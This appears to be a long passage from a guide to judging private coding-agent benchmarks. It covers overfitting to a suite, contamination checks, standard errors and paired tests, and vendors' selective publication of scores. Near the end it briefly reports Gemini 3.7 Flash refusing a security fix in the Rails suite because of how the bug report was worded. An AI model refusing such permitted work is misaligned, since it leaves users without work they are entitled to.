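A score can become misleading even if every task stays private. A toolmaker that tries many system prompts on its suite and keeps the best one is overfitting its product to those tasks, so some of the improvement disappears on new tasks.

Suppose a company compares ten equally good versions of an agent, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of three points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 4.6 points above its true level. The company has done nothing dishonest, but publishing that score beside a competitor's single attempt would unfairly favor its own product.

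Tuning can also reward habits that users dislike. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the company's model learned to think harder and work for more turns on difficult SWE-Bench Pro problems. Staff noticed in daily use that it overthought and checked its work too much.

Cognition owns FrontierCode and trains models that it ranks there. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-1.7* that the company had been refining its principles of good software engineering through FrontierCode "and now in training, with SWE-1.7". Cognition could train a model on those principles without using any FrontierCode tasks. The training is useful if the principles match what customers want, but if they partly reflect the tastes of the people who wrote the suite, the model will look better on FrontierCode than elsewhere.

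The results for SWE-1.7 fit either explanation. Training raised its FrontierCode 1.1 score by 12.2 points over Cognition's starting model, compared with 8.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. But the starting model scored only 30.1% on FrontierCode, which left more room to improve. As a share of the points the starting model missed, the gain was largest on Terminal-Bench.

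A comparison with another model looks more suspicious. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) reports that the company's SWE-1.7 is about two points behind Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's own suite, but 31 points behind on DeepSWE, the outside public suite that Luu examined.

Its successor, SWE-2, doesn't show the same pattern. Cognition advertised it as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on the company's own suite, FrontierCode 1.1. That result falls between those on two other benchmarks. SWE-2 leads Fable by 5.6 points on DeepSWE and trails it by 28.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.

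The usual defence against contamination is to split the suite in two. The team uses one part during development and holds out the other for the final score. This works only while the held-out score does not influence the product. If the team sees a poor result, changes the agent and tries again, it has started tuning on the held-out tasks too. The team should therefore record how often it uses those tasks and replace them once it has based a few product decisions on them.

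### What Arjmandi's precautions establish

Arjmandi combined several defences in a private suite of 256 tasks and stated their limits. On June 24, 2026, before any scored run, Arjmandi finalized a list of each model's training cutoff date. The latest applicable cutoff was January 31, for Opus 4.8. A 30-day margin moved this to March 2, and all 77 programming contest problems in the suite appeared after that date.

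Because the rule is mechanical, the owner can't adjust the date later to admit a convenient problem. The rule prevents training on the contest problems from affecting the results if the labs' published dates are correct. It doesn't stop an agent from looking up a solution, since the problems were already public when the agents attempted them in August. The date also has to change with each new model, because a model whose training ended in July could have seen contest problems from the spring.

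The rule also depends on testing the right model. Arjmandi warns in the list that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose name is similar to that of a model in the study, has training data from March. If a provider had substituted Flash-Lite for the study's model without notice, the date would not have protected the test.

The other 179 tasks come from the private code of Arjmandi's organization, so they are protected by secrecy rather than age. The agents worked in private copies of the code that contained no reference solutions or hidden tests. To prevent leaks, each copy's history included only the commits that led up to the task's starting point. Arjmandi deleted the copies after the study.

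The private task files also contain canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that should appear nowhere else. A lab that wants to keep test material out of its training data can search for these strings and remove the files that contain them. The owner can also ask a model to complete a string. If the model succeeds, it was almost certainly trained on the file. If it fails, it may still have been trained on the file without retaining the string, or the lab may have removed the string and kept the rest.

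Arjmandi never ran this check on the models in the study. It would also have missed any training on code from the test sessions, because the copies that the agents used contained no canary strings. An owner who wants to detect such training could put a different string in each provider's copy, though the string may let an agent identify the task as a test.

Arjmandi therefore claims only what documented training dates and private origins can establish, and says that this evidence doesn't rule out exposure by other routes. Other owners should word their claims the same way. An owner can support "no known exposure before August 2026" with records, but would need to know what was in the labs' training data to call a suite "uncontaminated".

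### Testing a model for exposure

An owner can adapt OpenAI's method and ask the model for the answer. For the bookshop task, the question might give the first sentence of the complaint and ask for the rest, or ask what the programmer called the new function. A correct `escape_field` is weak evidence of contamination because the name is easy to guess. Reproducing an odd name, an invented customer or a spelling mistake from the original prompt would be much stronger evidence. Asking the same questions of a model whose training ended before the task existed shows how much a model can get right by guessing.

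To check whether answers had leaked, OpenAI gave the questioning model the full reference solution. If the owner of a private suite did this with a commercial model, the answers would be exposed to that model's provider. The owner can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own computer to do the questioning. The provider of the model under test still receives the questions, so it is sensible to use a small sample of tasks and retire them afterwards.

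Rewriting the tasks tests whether the model relies on memory of the originals. The owner could turn the bookshop into a library, rename the functions and use a semicolon instead of a comma, while keeping the problem equally hard. A model that repeats the old patch will fail, but one that learned the general idea of the fix from the leaked task will still pass. A steady score therefore doesn't prove the model never saw the original.

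Rewriting tasks can also lower a score for reasons other than contamination, such as a less clear prompt. Liu and Han cite a study in which the model least affected by rewrites differed between two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The owner should therefore use the same harness for both versions of the tasks and rerun the originals to see how much the score changes by chance.

Comparing old tasks with new ones is the most natural check for an owner who regularly refreshes the suite, as Cursor does. Exposure should help a model on the old tasks but not the new ones. But new tasks may also be harder, so a fall in one model's score means little by itself. The owner needs a second model, B, to estimate the change in difficulty for the first, A:

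extra fall = (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score)

If B is about as capable as A and was never exposed to the old tasks, a large positive result suggests that A had an unfair advantage on them. The choice of B can change the conclusion, as the change from FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0 shows.

### Why scores fell on FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition published these scores on October 27, 2026, with each model at its best effort level.

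| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

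Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Its score dropped 17 points more than Opus 5.5's, and the difference looks like the result of tuning on the old version.

But the tasks also became harder. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. Harder tasks needn't affect all models equally, because a model that could barely manage the old tasks may fail many new ones that a stronger model can still solve.

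Kimi K3 is a better comparison than Opus, because Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. Kimi K3 fell by 26.5 points, 0.4 more than SWE-2, so SWE-2's lead grew from 5.8 points on the old version to 6.2 on the new one. If Cognition's training had mainly taught SWE-2 the peculiarities of the old tasks, that lead should have shrunk. SWE-2 also beats Kimi K3 by 4.5 to 5.8 points on DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench, none of which belongs to Cognition. Harder tasks are therefore the more likely explanation for most of SWE-2's fall.

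This comparison can't rule out tuning to FrontierCode's general style. Both versions of FrontierCode follow the same method and reward many of the same habits, such as reusing a project's existing code. A model that Cognition trained in those habits would keep its advantage when the tasks changed. Kimi K3 may also have seen the public fixes behind some of the old tasks, in which case both models could have lost the same unfair advantage.

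Four weeks later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0 for a new model, also trained from Kimi K3, against 24.1% for SWE-2. SWE-2.1 improved even more on three outside suites: by 25.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 27.0 on ProgramBench and 22.4 on SWE Marathon. These gains are good evidence that the model improved broadly and was not just tuned to Cognition's own test.

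Still, SWE-2.1 looks closer to the best models on FrontierCode than on most other suites. It trails Opus 5.5 by 6.0 points on FrontierCode, but by 15.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 18.2 on SWE Marathon and 21.0 on ProgramBench. The gap is 6.4 on SWE-Atlas QA, which tests models on questions about code. Kimi K3.1, a newer relative of the model Cognition started from, scores less than half as much as SWE-2.1 on FrontierCode but beats it by almost ten points on Terminal-Bench.

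Training a model for the kind of work in FrontierCode would produce this pattern even if the model had never seen the suite's tasks. For a buyer whose work is similar, the advantage may be real. Other buyers should give more weight to the outside suites, or try SWE-2.1 and Opus 5.5 on their own tasks that Cognition has never seen.

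## How large a difference has to be

A model can outscore a better one by luck, even if neither has seen the tasks. The score depends partly on which tasks of a given kind the suite's owner happened to choose. It also depends on the run, since a model often answers the same task differently when rerun. And a grader that is a person or a language model might have given the same work a different verdict, as Luu found when he regraded published solutions.

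*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a suite's tasks as a random draw from all the tasks its owner could have used. Owners rarely choose tasks at random, but the assumption lets us calculate how much the score would vary with other tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows why this variation matters even for models that never change their answers. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Rerunning the same questions gives the same scores, but another 100 questions of the same kind could easily put A ahead.

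The choice of tasks adds random variation to the results unless the owner cares about only these exact tasks. Wang gives the example of a driving test with published questions. The same applies to a team checking whether an update has broken any of 40 essential jobs.

### The margin around one score

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from its true value by chance. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

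standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that scores 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50% to 70%. The standard error covers both the choice of tasks and the variation in the model's answers.

If two models attempt separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 6.9 points here. The scores then have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

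| Tasks | Standard error at 60% | Gap needed between two separately sampled scores |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.7 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 4 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

The 95% range relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for suites with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For a model that passes 38 of 40 tasks, the approximation gives an impossible range of 88% to 102%. The Wilson interval, an alternative that always stays between 0% and 100%, gives 83.5% to 98.6%.

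### What pairing gains

Most owners give every configuration the same tasks, so they can compare results task by task. Suppose A passes 62 of 100 tasks and B passes 58. They get the same result on 80 tasks, A alone solves 12, and B alone solves 8. The difference is 4 points, and its standard error is

√(12 + 8 − (12 − 8)²/100)/100 ≈ 4.5 points

The 95% range is about −5 to +13 points. Treating the scores as separate samples would widen it to about −10 to +18.

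Like the earlier calculation for DeepSWE, McNemar's exact test treats the 20 tasks on which A and B disagree as coin tosses. If the models were equally good, a split of 12 to 8 or a more lopsided one would happen about half the time (p ≈ 0.5), so the result is no evidence that A is better. To meet the usual 5% threshold, A would have to win 15 of the 20, a lead of ten points. If the models disagreed on five or fewer tasks, A couldn't meet the threshold even by winning all of them.

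Sonnet solved six more of Fullscript's 36 tasks than Haiku did. That lead is statistically significant under McNemar's test only if Haiku solved no task that Sonnet missed. If Haiku solved one such task, Sonnet must have solved seven that Haiku missed, and a split of 7 to 1 gives p = 0.07.

Pairing helps because models tend to do badly on the same tasks. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. This gives readers a rough rule when an owner publishes only totals. If both models attempted the same tasks once and scored around 60%, the gap should be at least 10 points on 100 tasks, or 15 points on 40, before readers treat it as a real difference. Wang derived the rule from tests that mark each answer right or wrong, so it may not hold for rubric scores.

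### Why repeated attempts are not new tasks

A team that can run 100 attempts per configuration could try 100 tasks once each or 20 tasks five times each. Miller works through a case in which task difficulty is spread evenly, from tasks the model never solves to tasks it always solves. Under that assumption, the standard errors are as follows.

| How the team spends 100 attempts | Standard error of the score |
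|---|---|
| 100 tasks, once each | 5.0 points |
| 50 tasks, twice each | 5.8 points |
| 20 tasks, five times each | 7.6 points |
| 10 tasks, ten times each | 10.0 points |

Five attempts at one task show how reliably the model solves that task, but not how well it would do on tasks the owner left out. A team that treats five attempts at each of 20 tasks as 100 separate results will report a standard error of 5.0 points when the real one is 7.6. It can get the correct figure by averaging the attempts at each task, then calculating the standard error from the 20 averages. Real-SWE, with ten tasks and eight attempts at each, is close to the bottom row.

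Related tasks cause a similar problem. On a public reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Ten tasks from one module of a company's code may also pass or fail together, and the standard error calculation should then treat the module as a group.

Repeated attempts are more useful in a paired comparison. Pairing cancels much of the variation in task difficulty but none of the variation in answers, because one model's lucky attempt is independent of the other's. Wang found that in paired comparisons, the variation in answers is usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a public suite of 164 short programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points without pairing and 8 points with it. Averaging enough repeated answers in a paired comparison can reduce this to 2 to 4 points.

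### How much scores change in a rerun

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Although nothing changed between runs, each configuration's highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, but setting it to zero did not stop the variation. One configuration still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. The change also lowered another model's average score by 11 points, so it altered what the test measured without making the result repeatable. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

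Small differences early in an attempt can change its outcome. In two attempts at adding a method to the web framework Django, the first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical. The model then decided to "search for" the relevant code in one attempt and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first, it searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

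An agent may finish a task in one run but not in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that this happened in 42% of the combinations of task and configuration it tested.

The strongest current models may vary less from run to run than the three open-weight models Bjarnason and colleagues tested. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in Liu and Han's three runs.

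Bjarnason and colleagues calculate from their results that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each configuration, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These runs all use the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so they can show that one agent does better on those tasks, but not that it would do better on another 500 of the same kind. Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper because its confidence intervals account for the variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks.

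Liu and Han calculated how large a difference their task sets could detect. Switching harness changed the result on only about six of the 45 hard tasks, so McNemar's test would detect a true gap of 12.9 points only about half the time. Detecting any gap four times in five would take at least 55 tasks. With their larger set of about 445 tasks, the test would detect a gap of 5.2 points that often.

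Even the larger set produced a false alarm. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. With only the second run, Liu and Han would have reported an effect that the first run didn't show.

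### Comparing many models and picking the best run

A table of nine models contains 36 possible pairs. If all nine were equally good, about two of those pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by using a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows. With 36 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014 instead of 0.05.

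Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, and these ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. A paired test might separate more of the models, but Chandrahas couldn't run one because results for individual questions weren't public. Still, very few private suites have even a tenth as many questions as MMLU.

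A team that plans a single comparison, such as a new model against its current one, doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. If it tries eight new models and reports only the one that beat the current model, it has made eight comparisons and should correct for all of them.

Picking the best of several runs raises a score, just as picking the best of several prompts does. If runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Reporting each model at its best effort level causes a milder form of this problem, because the best level is partly the luckiest one. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested a statistical correction in simulations with 500 tasks. The correction reduced the inflation, but two models half a point apart remained hard to rank. A simpler remedy is to publish the average of all runs, or to run the winner again and publish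 only the new result.

### One success and consistent success

An average pass rate of 80% could mean that an agent always solves the same 80% of the tasks, or that it solves every task four times out of five. Someone who checks each result and can try again may prefer the second agent. The first is safer for a process that runs unattended, if the team knows which tasks not to give it.

"Pass@k" is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" is the chance that all of them do. One configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

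Strong models can also be inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 short prompts, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

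The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts and Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 points. On the strict score, Astra got 92.4% and Opus got 63.0%, a gap of 29.4 points. Refusals account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall.

Much of the wider gap follows from the scoring rule, because one failure in 16 attempts fails the whole family. If failures were random, Astra would complete only about 70% of families and Opus about 23%. Both did much better because their failures were concentrated on certain prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on every attempt, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right. The margins of error also grow, from 1.5 and 2.6 points on single attempts to 4.3 and 7.6 on the strict score, so a consistency score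 needs its own margin of error.

These results probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several older models had failed. The prompts also involve no tools or long tasks. But the method works for any suite. An owner who has run each configuration three times can report, without further runs, how many tasks it solved every time and how many it solved at least once.

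### Choosing the number of tasks and reruns

A small team should first decide how large a difference would change its choice. For example, it might need a ten-point gain to justify a model that costs twice as much. It should then run both configurations twice on the tasks it already has and calculate d, the share of tasks on which the two configurations get different results in a single run, and f, the share on which a configuration's result changes when it is rerun.

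For pass-or-fail tasks with one attempt each, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to approximately

tasks needed = 8 × d ÷ (difference)²

This number of tasks detects a true difference of that size about four times in five.

| Difference to detect | Tasks if 15% of results differ | Tasks if 30% of results differ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 53 | 107 |
| 10 points | 120 | 240 |
| 5 points | 480 | 960 |
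| 3 points | 1,333 | 2,667 |

The formula is slightly optimistic. For Liu and Han's 5.2-point gap it gives 414 tasks, whereas their exact calculation gives 447.

If each configuration makes K attempts at every task, the team can replace d with (d − f) + f/K. With the shares from Liu and Han's hard tasks (d = 26%, f = 13%), a suite of 100 tasks can detect a gap of about 14 points with one attempt per task, 12 with three, and 10 with an unlimited number. Doubling the suite to 200 tasks would help as much as unlimited attempts, so adding tasks is better if the team can write them easily. If it can't, two or three attempts per task are worthwhile, but more add little. A 40-task suite can detect a gap of about 23 points with one attempt per task and about 19 with three.

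A team that wants to know which model is best in any harness will learn more by spending its money on a second harness than on more tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the reliability of rankings on 22 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed configurations scored at least 0.935, while rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Because the benchmarks covered so few harnesses, even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

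The team should write down its plan before the main test, including the smallest difference the test can detect. Arjmandi planned a study with a minimum of 8 to 10 points, then cut the attempts per task from three to two and raised that minimum to about 12. Readers can therefore tell that the study was too small to rule out a five-point harness effect.

For each task, the team should average each configuration's scores across its attempts and subtract one average from the other. It should then calculate a 95% range from these differences. Chandrahas's evalci, a free Python program, does this from a table of results. It also offers McNemar's test, Holm's correction and ranges for grouped tasks.

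If the range excludes zero, the team can report a winner, along with the range. If it includes zero, the result is a tie only if the whole range lies within the difference the team decided in advance to ignore. Otherwise, it is undecided. The earlier range of −5 to +13 points is undecided for a team that cares about a ten-point difference, because A could still be that much better. Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over four models, with a 90% range of −0.9 to +1.2, which is a tie for a team that doesn't care about a two-point difference.

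An undecided team can write more tasks, but it should fix the new total in advance. Checking after every few tasks and stopping as soon as the range excludes zero makes it more likely that a chance difference will look real. If avoiding a wrong choice isn't worth the time and money more tasks would take, the team can take the cheaper or faster configuration and report the quality comparison as undecided.

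## Checking the suite's owner and its disclosures

A margin of error accounts for chance, but not for an owner who leaves out a bad result. When the tasks are secret, outsiders have to trust that the tasks match the owner's description, that every model attempted them under the same conditions, that the grader works, and that the published table includes unfavorable results. How much they should trust the owner depends on what it stands to gain and what evidence it offers in place of the tasks themselves.

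### What Cursor stands to gain

Cursor sells the models it ranks, including its own Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench 3.1, just behind Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%. Cursor also uses the scores to promote new models. When it began offering Fable 5.1, it told customers that the model was the most capable it had run on CursorBench 3.2, with a score of 73.4%.

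Anthropic's profile of Cursor's evaluator calls the company "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model alongside its own. The profile promotes Fable 5, which had just set a record on CursorBench, so Anthropic benefits if readers trust the judge. In April 2026, before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's rival SpaceX had obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. *Cursor is now a part of SpaceX* (Cursor, 2026) announced on August 14 that the sale was complete and presented Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two companies could build together. Any Grok model that Cursor ranks is now its parent company's product.

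There are still good reasons to trust Cursor. Its customers can choose among several labs' models, and those who get poor results from a highly ranked one may switch to another app. Jain explains that Cursor also uses its evaluations to improve its agent, so a suite that overrated Composer would mislead the company's engineers.

Cursor has also published results that hurt it. On version 4.0, it listed Composer 2.5 in row 73 of 81. On version 4.1, Grok 4.7 at its best setting ranks 22nd, scoring 48.6% at $10.19 a task, while Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored 50.0% at $2.85. Cursor could hardly have meant that table to sell Grok. When Grok 4.5 tied with Opus 5 at high effort on version 3.2, Cursor marked Grok's scores with a star and disclosed that Grok's training data had included Cursor's code, which outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise.

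Even if a company measures honestly, it can publish selectively. Version 4.1 has 53 rows, down from 81, and no longer includes Composer. Two outside models that beat Grok 4.7 on version 4.0 are also missing. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 47.7% at $0.98 a task, while Grok scored 46.3% at $6.01. Cursor also dropped several older Anthropic and OpenAI models, so it may not have rerun every model on the new tasks. But its undated changelog for 4.1 mentions only the changes to the tasks and the time limit, so readers can't tell why any model is missing.

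A suite can also favor its owner's model without anyone intending it. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulated harness that matched its command-line app, and CursorBench's tasks come from people who use Cursor's software. Composer would probably do well on such tasks even if Cursor were impartial.

An outside test gives some reassurance because it produced the same order as CursorBench 3.1 on tasks chosen by Artificial Analysis. On that company's index of coding agents, Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 scored 65 in Codex, and Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's app.

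Copies of Cursor's scores on other sites don't verify them independently, because they repeat the same measurements. Epoch AI takes its CursorBench results from Cursor's public table. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) marks many of the scores "confirmed", but this means only that they appear on Cursor's page, and it warns in the same entries that nobody can reproduce them independently.

### Choosing what to publish

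Accurate scores can give a false impression if the owner chooses which ones to show. Composer 2.5 was third on CursorBench 3.1 when the other models ran at their highest effort levels. When they ran at their default levels, Composer was first, ahead of Opus 4.7 at 61.6% and GPT-5.5 at 59.2%. Both comparisons are useful, since many customers never change the default, but an advertisement that gave only one would mislead some readers.

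Owners may also leave out runs for reasons that seem sensible to them. Snorkel AI's published Senior SWE-Bench results all use mini-SWE-agent. At a talk in July 2026, Ehrenberg said the company had also tried Claude Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Both did somewhat better, but not by enough for the company to report them separately. The omission was probably harmless, but someone who read only the table wouldn't know about it.

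#### The September 2026 launches

In the first week of September 2026, four companies announced new models and gave each one's score on DeepSWE, the public suite that Luu examined. Fable 5.1 had 67.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that someone who looked only at the published scores might conclude that Meta had the best coding model. But the four figures didn't come from one controlled experiment. (Even if they had, the 1.3 points between Muse Spark and Astra are worth about one and a half of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.)

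The companies built their comparison tables partly from one another's results. Google disclosed that most of the scores it listed for other companies' models came from those companies. Meta took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from the suite's public leaderboard. OpenAI's table has the same block of four Terminal-Bench scores as Anthropic's announcement, which Marie considers strong evidence of copying.

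Marie accepts quoting a published score if the source is clear and the test conditions match. The comparison is unfair if a company gives its new model the latest harness, the highest effort level and many attempts to find good settings, but quotes an older result that a competitor got at lower effort.

Two companies can also publish very different scores for the same model. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% and 46.7%. Opus leads in both tables, but by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's. Marie suspects that the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring differed. Readers can see the discrepancy because both companies published results, but a private suite usually has only one published score for each model, so readers couldn't spot a similar difference.

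Even a single owner's table can compare scores obtained under different conditions. On CursorBench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% at Max effort and Fable 5.2 scored 60.0%. According to LLMReference, Anthropic notes in its documentation for Fable 5.2 that Cursor attributes part of the new model's score to improvements in the prompt and harness. The 8.2-point gain therefore isn't all due to the model, but readers couldn't tell that from a chart showing only the two names and scores.

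#### What happened at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that a few companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the score of the one they preferred. One company tested 27 private versions before a release. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 rating points.

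LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied that the site favored large labs, saying that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also argued that the different scores *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported for identical models were within the expected noise. One pair scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of roughly 20 points or more.

That reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a company benefits from noise by choosing the highest of several noisy scores. But noise of that size wouldn't produce a 100-point gain. If each score has a margin of 20 points, the highest score among ten identical models will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 will be about 20 points too high. Most of the simulated gain probably came from real differences in quality between variants, and a company that releases its best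 variant has earned that part of the gain.

The site, now called Arena, has rules that deal with much of the problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that a score from anonymous testing remains "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes. This amounts to retesting the winning model, so the final score should contain little of the original luck. A lab that wants a score published before the full release must confirm in writing that the two models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Arena won't stop a public model's test once it has begun. It has also logged every change to its methodology since July 2025.

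Labs may still privately test several variants, withdraw them, and receive their results. Readers therefore can't see how many versions a lab tried, but this matters less now that the winning version has to be scored again. A private suite's owner could adopt the same rule without revealing any tasks.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Luu could regrade solutions from Senior SWE-Bench because Snorkel AI had published them, along with half of the tasks. A similar audit of CursorBench would need Cursor's help.

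Publishing tasks also lets outsiders repair a suite. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks by using software to flag suspicious ones, having AI agents investigate each flagged task, and then having five experienced engineers review it independently. Dan and colleagues had a model compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. They then ran four configurations on every task and had another model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. These runs exposed 39 suspicious tasks that the earlier checks had missed. The team repaired some of the faulty tasks and discarded others, which left 642.

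If the owner publishes the submitted code, outsiders can also look for faults that the grader missed. *TestJack* (2026) uses an AI agent to examine solutions that passed a benchmark. The agent looks for code that the official tests never ran, then writes tests to demonstrate any faults it finds.

Publishing a suite's tasks can make its scores harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that the best models went from solving 23.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to 80.3% in eight months, but agents can copy many of the fixes from the web. A suite's owner can give outsiders some evidence in several ways without publishing the whole suite.

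#### Publishing half of the suite

Snorkel AI chose Senior SWE-Bench's 50 public and 50 private tasks so that current models would score about the same on both halves. If a later model does much better on the public half, it may have seen those tasks. But with only 50 tasks in each half, a gap could also arise by chance. Fable 5 solved 29.1% of the tasks to Snorkel AI's quality standard. If the two halves were random samples, a model at that level would need a gap of about 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Matching the halves should lower that threshold somewhat. Only Snorkel AI can run the private half, so the check also depends on the suite's owner.

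#### Publishing samples and old versions

Cursor's report on Composer 2 gives an example of a CursorBench prompt, a task about a program that retries a failed operation. Cursor picked this task, so it doesn't show that the others are as good. A random sample would be better evidence. Arjmandi used a suitable method to fill 56 of the 80 places in the main comparison. Software turned each task's name into a code and took tasks in the order of their codes, so nobody picked them by hand. An owner could use the same method to decide which tasks to publish.

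Owners can also publish tasks after using them. Google's Android Bench, which tests models on Android programming, comes close to this. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) records that the dataset became available on July 8, 2026, the day Google archived the results of several older models. Outsiders can now run the tasks. But Google also moved the suite to new testing software that day, so a rerun might differ from an old score even if the old score was correct.

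An old version is worth releasing only if readers know what has changed since. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes fixes to 19 tasks, and each task has a changelog. The changelog for CursorBench 4.1 has the entry "Modified instruction following problems", so readers can't tell how many tasks changed or whether they became harder.

#### Publishing results without tasks

An owner can also publish each configuration's result on every task, using labels such as "task 17", without revealing the tasks themselves. Readers could then compare configurations task by task and see whether a lead depends on a few tasks. The Rails project publishes a grid of such results for its open suite. In August 2026, the grid showed Gemini 3.7 Flash passing 45 of 63 attempts, and Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that the model had refused a security fix because of how the bug report was worded. A buyer could avoid that failure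 by rewording the request, but wouldn't know this from the total alone.

#### Fixing the tasks in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the file. An owner can therefore publish the hash of a secret set of tasks before testing and show the tasks to an auditor later. If the auditor computes the same hash from those tasks, the owner hasn't changed them since publishing it.

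Arjmandi saved a hash of the list of 80 tasks on August 5, 2026, before the main run, and printed part of the hash in the paper. A reviewer could use that part to check that the list hadn't changed since the paper came out. To prove that it hadn't changed since August 5, Arjmandi would have needed to give the hash to someone else that day, or post it somewhere with a date the owner couldn't alter. A hash also doesn't show that the tasks are fair or rule out that the owner prepared several lists and revealed the most convenient one.

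#### Letting someone else run it

A rerun by an outside body is better evidence than any of these arrangements, because it can detect mistakes in the testing itself. Arjmandi offers to show the suite, under a non-disclosure agreement, to an artifact-evaluation committee, which checks the software and data behind a paper. The offer alone doesn't verify the results, but an owner who had invented them probably wouldn't make it.

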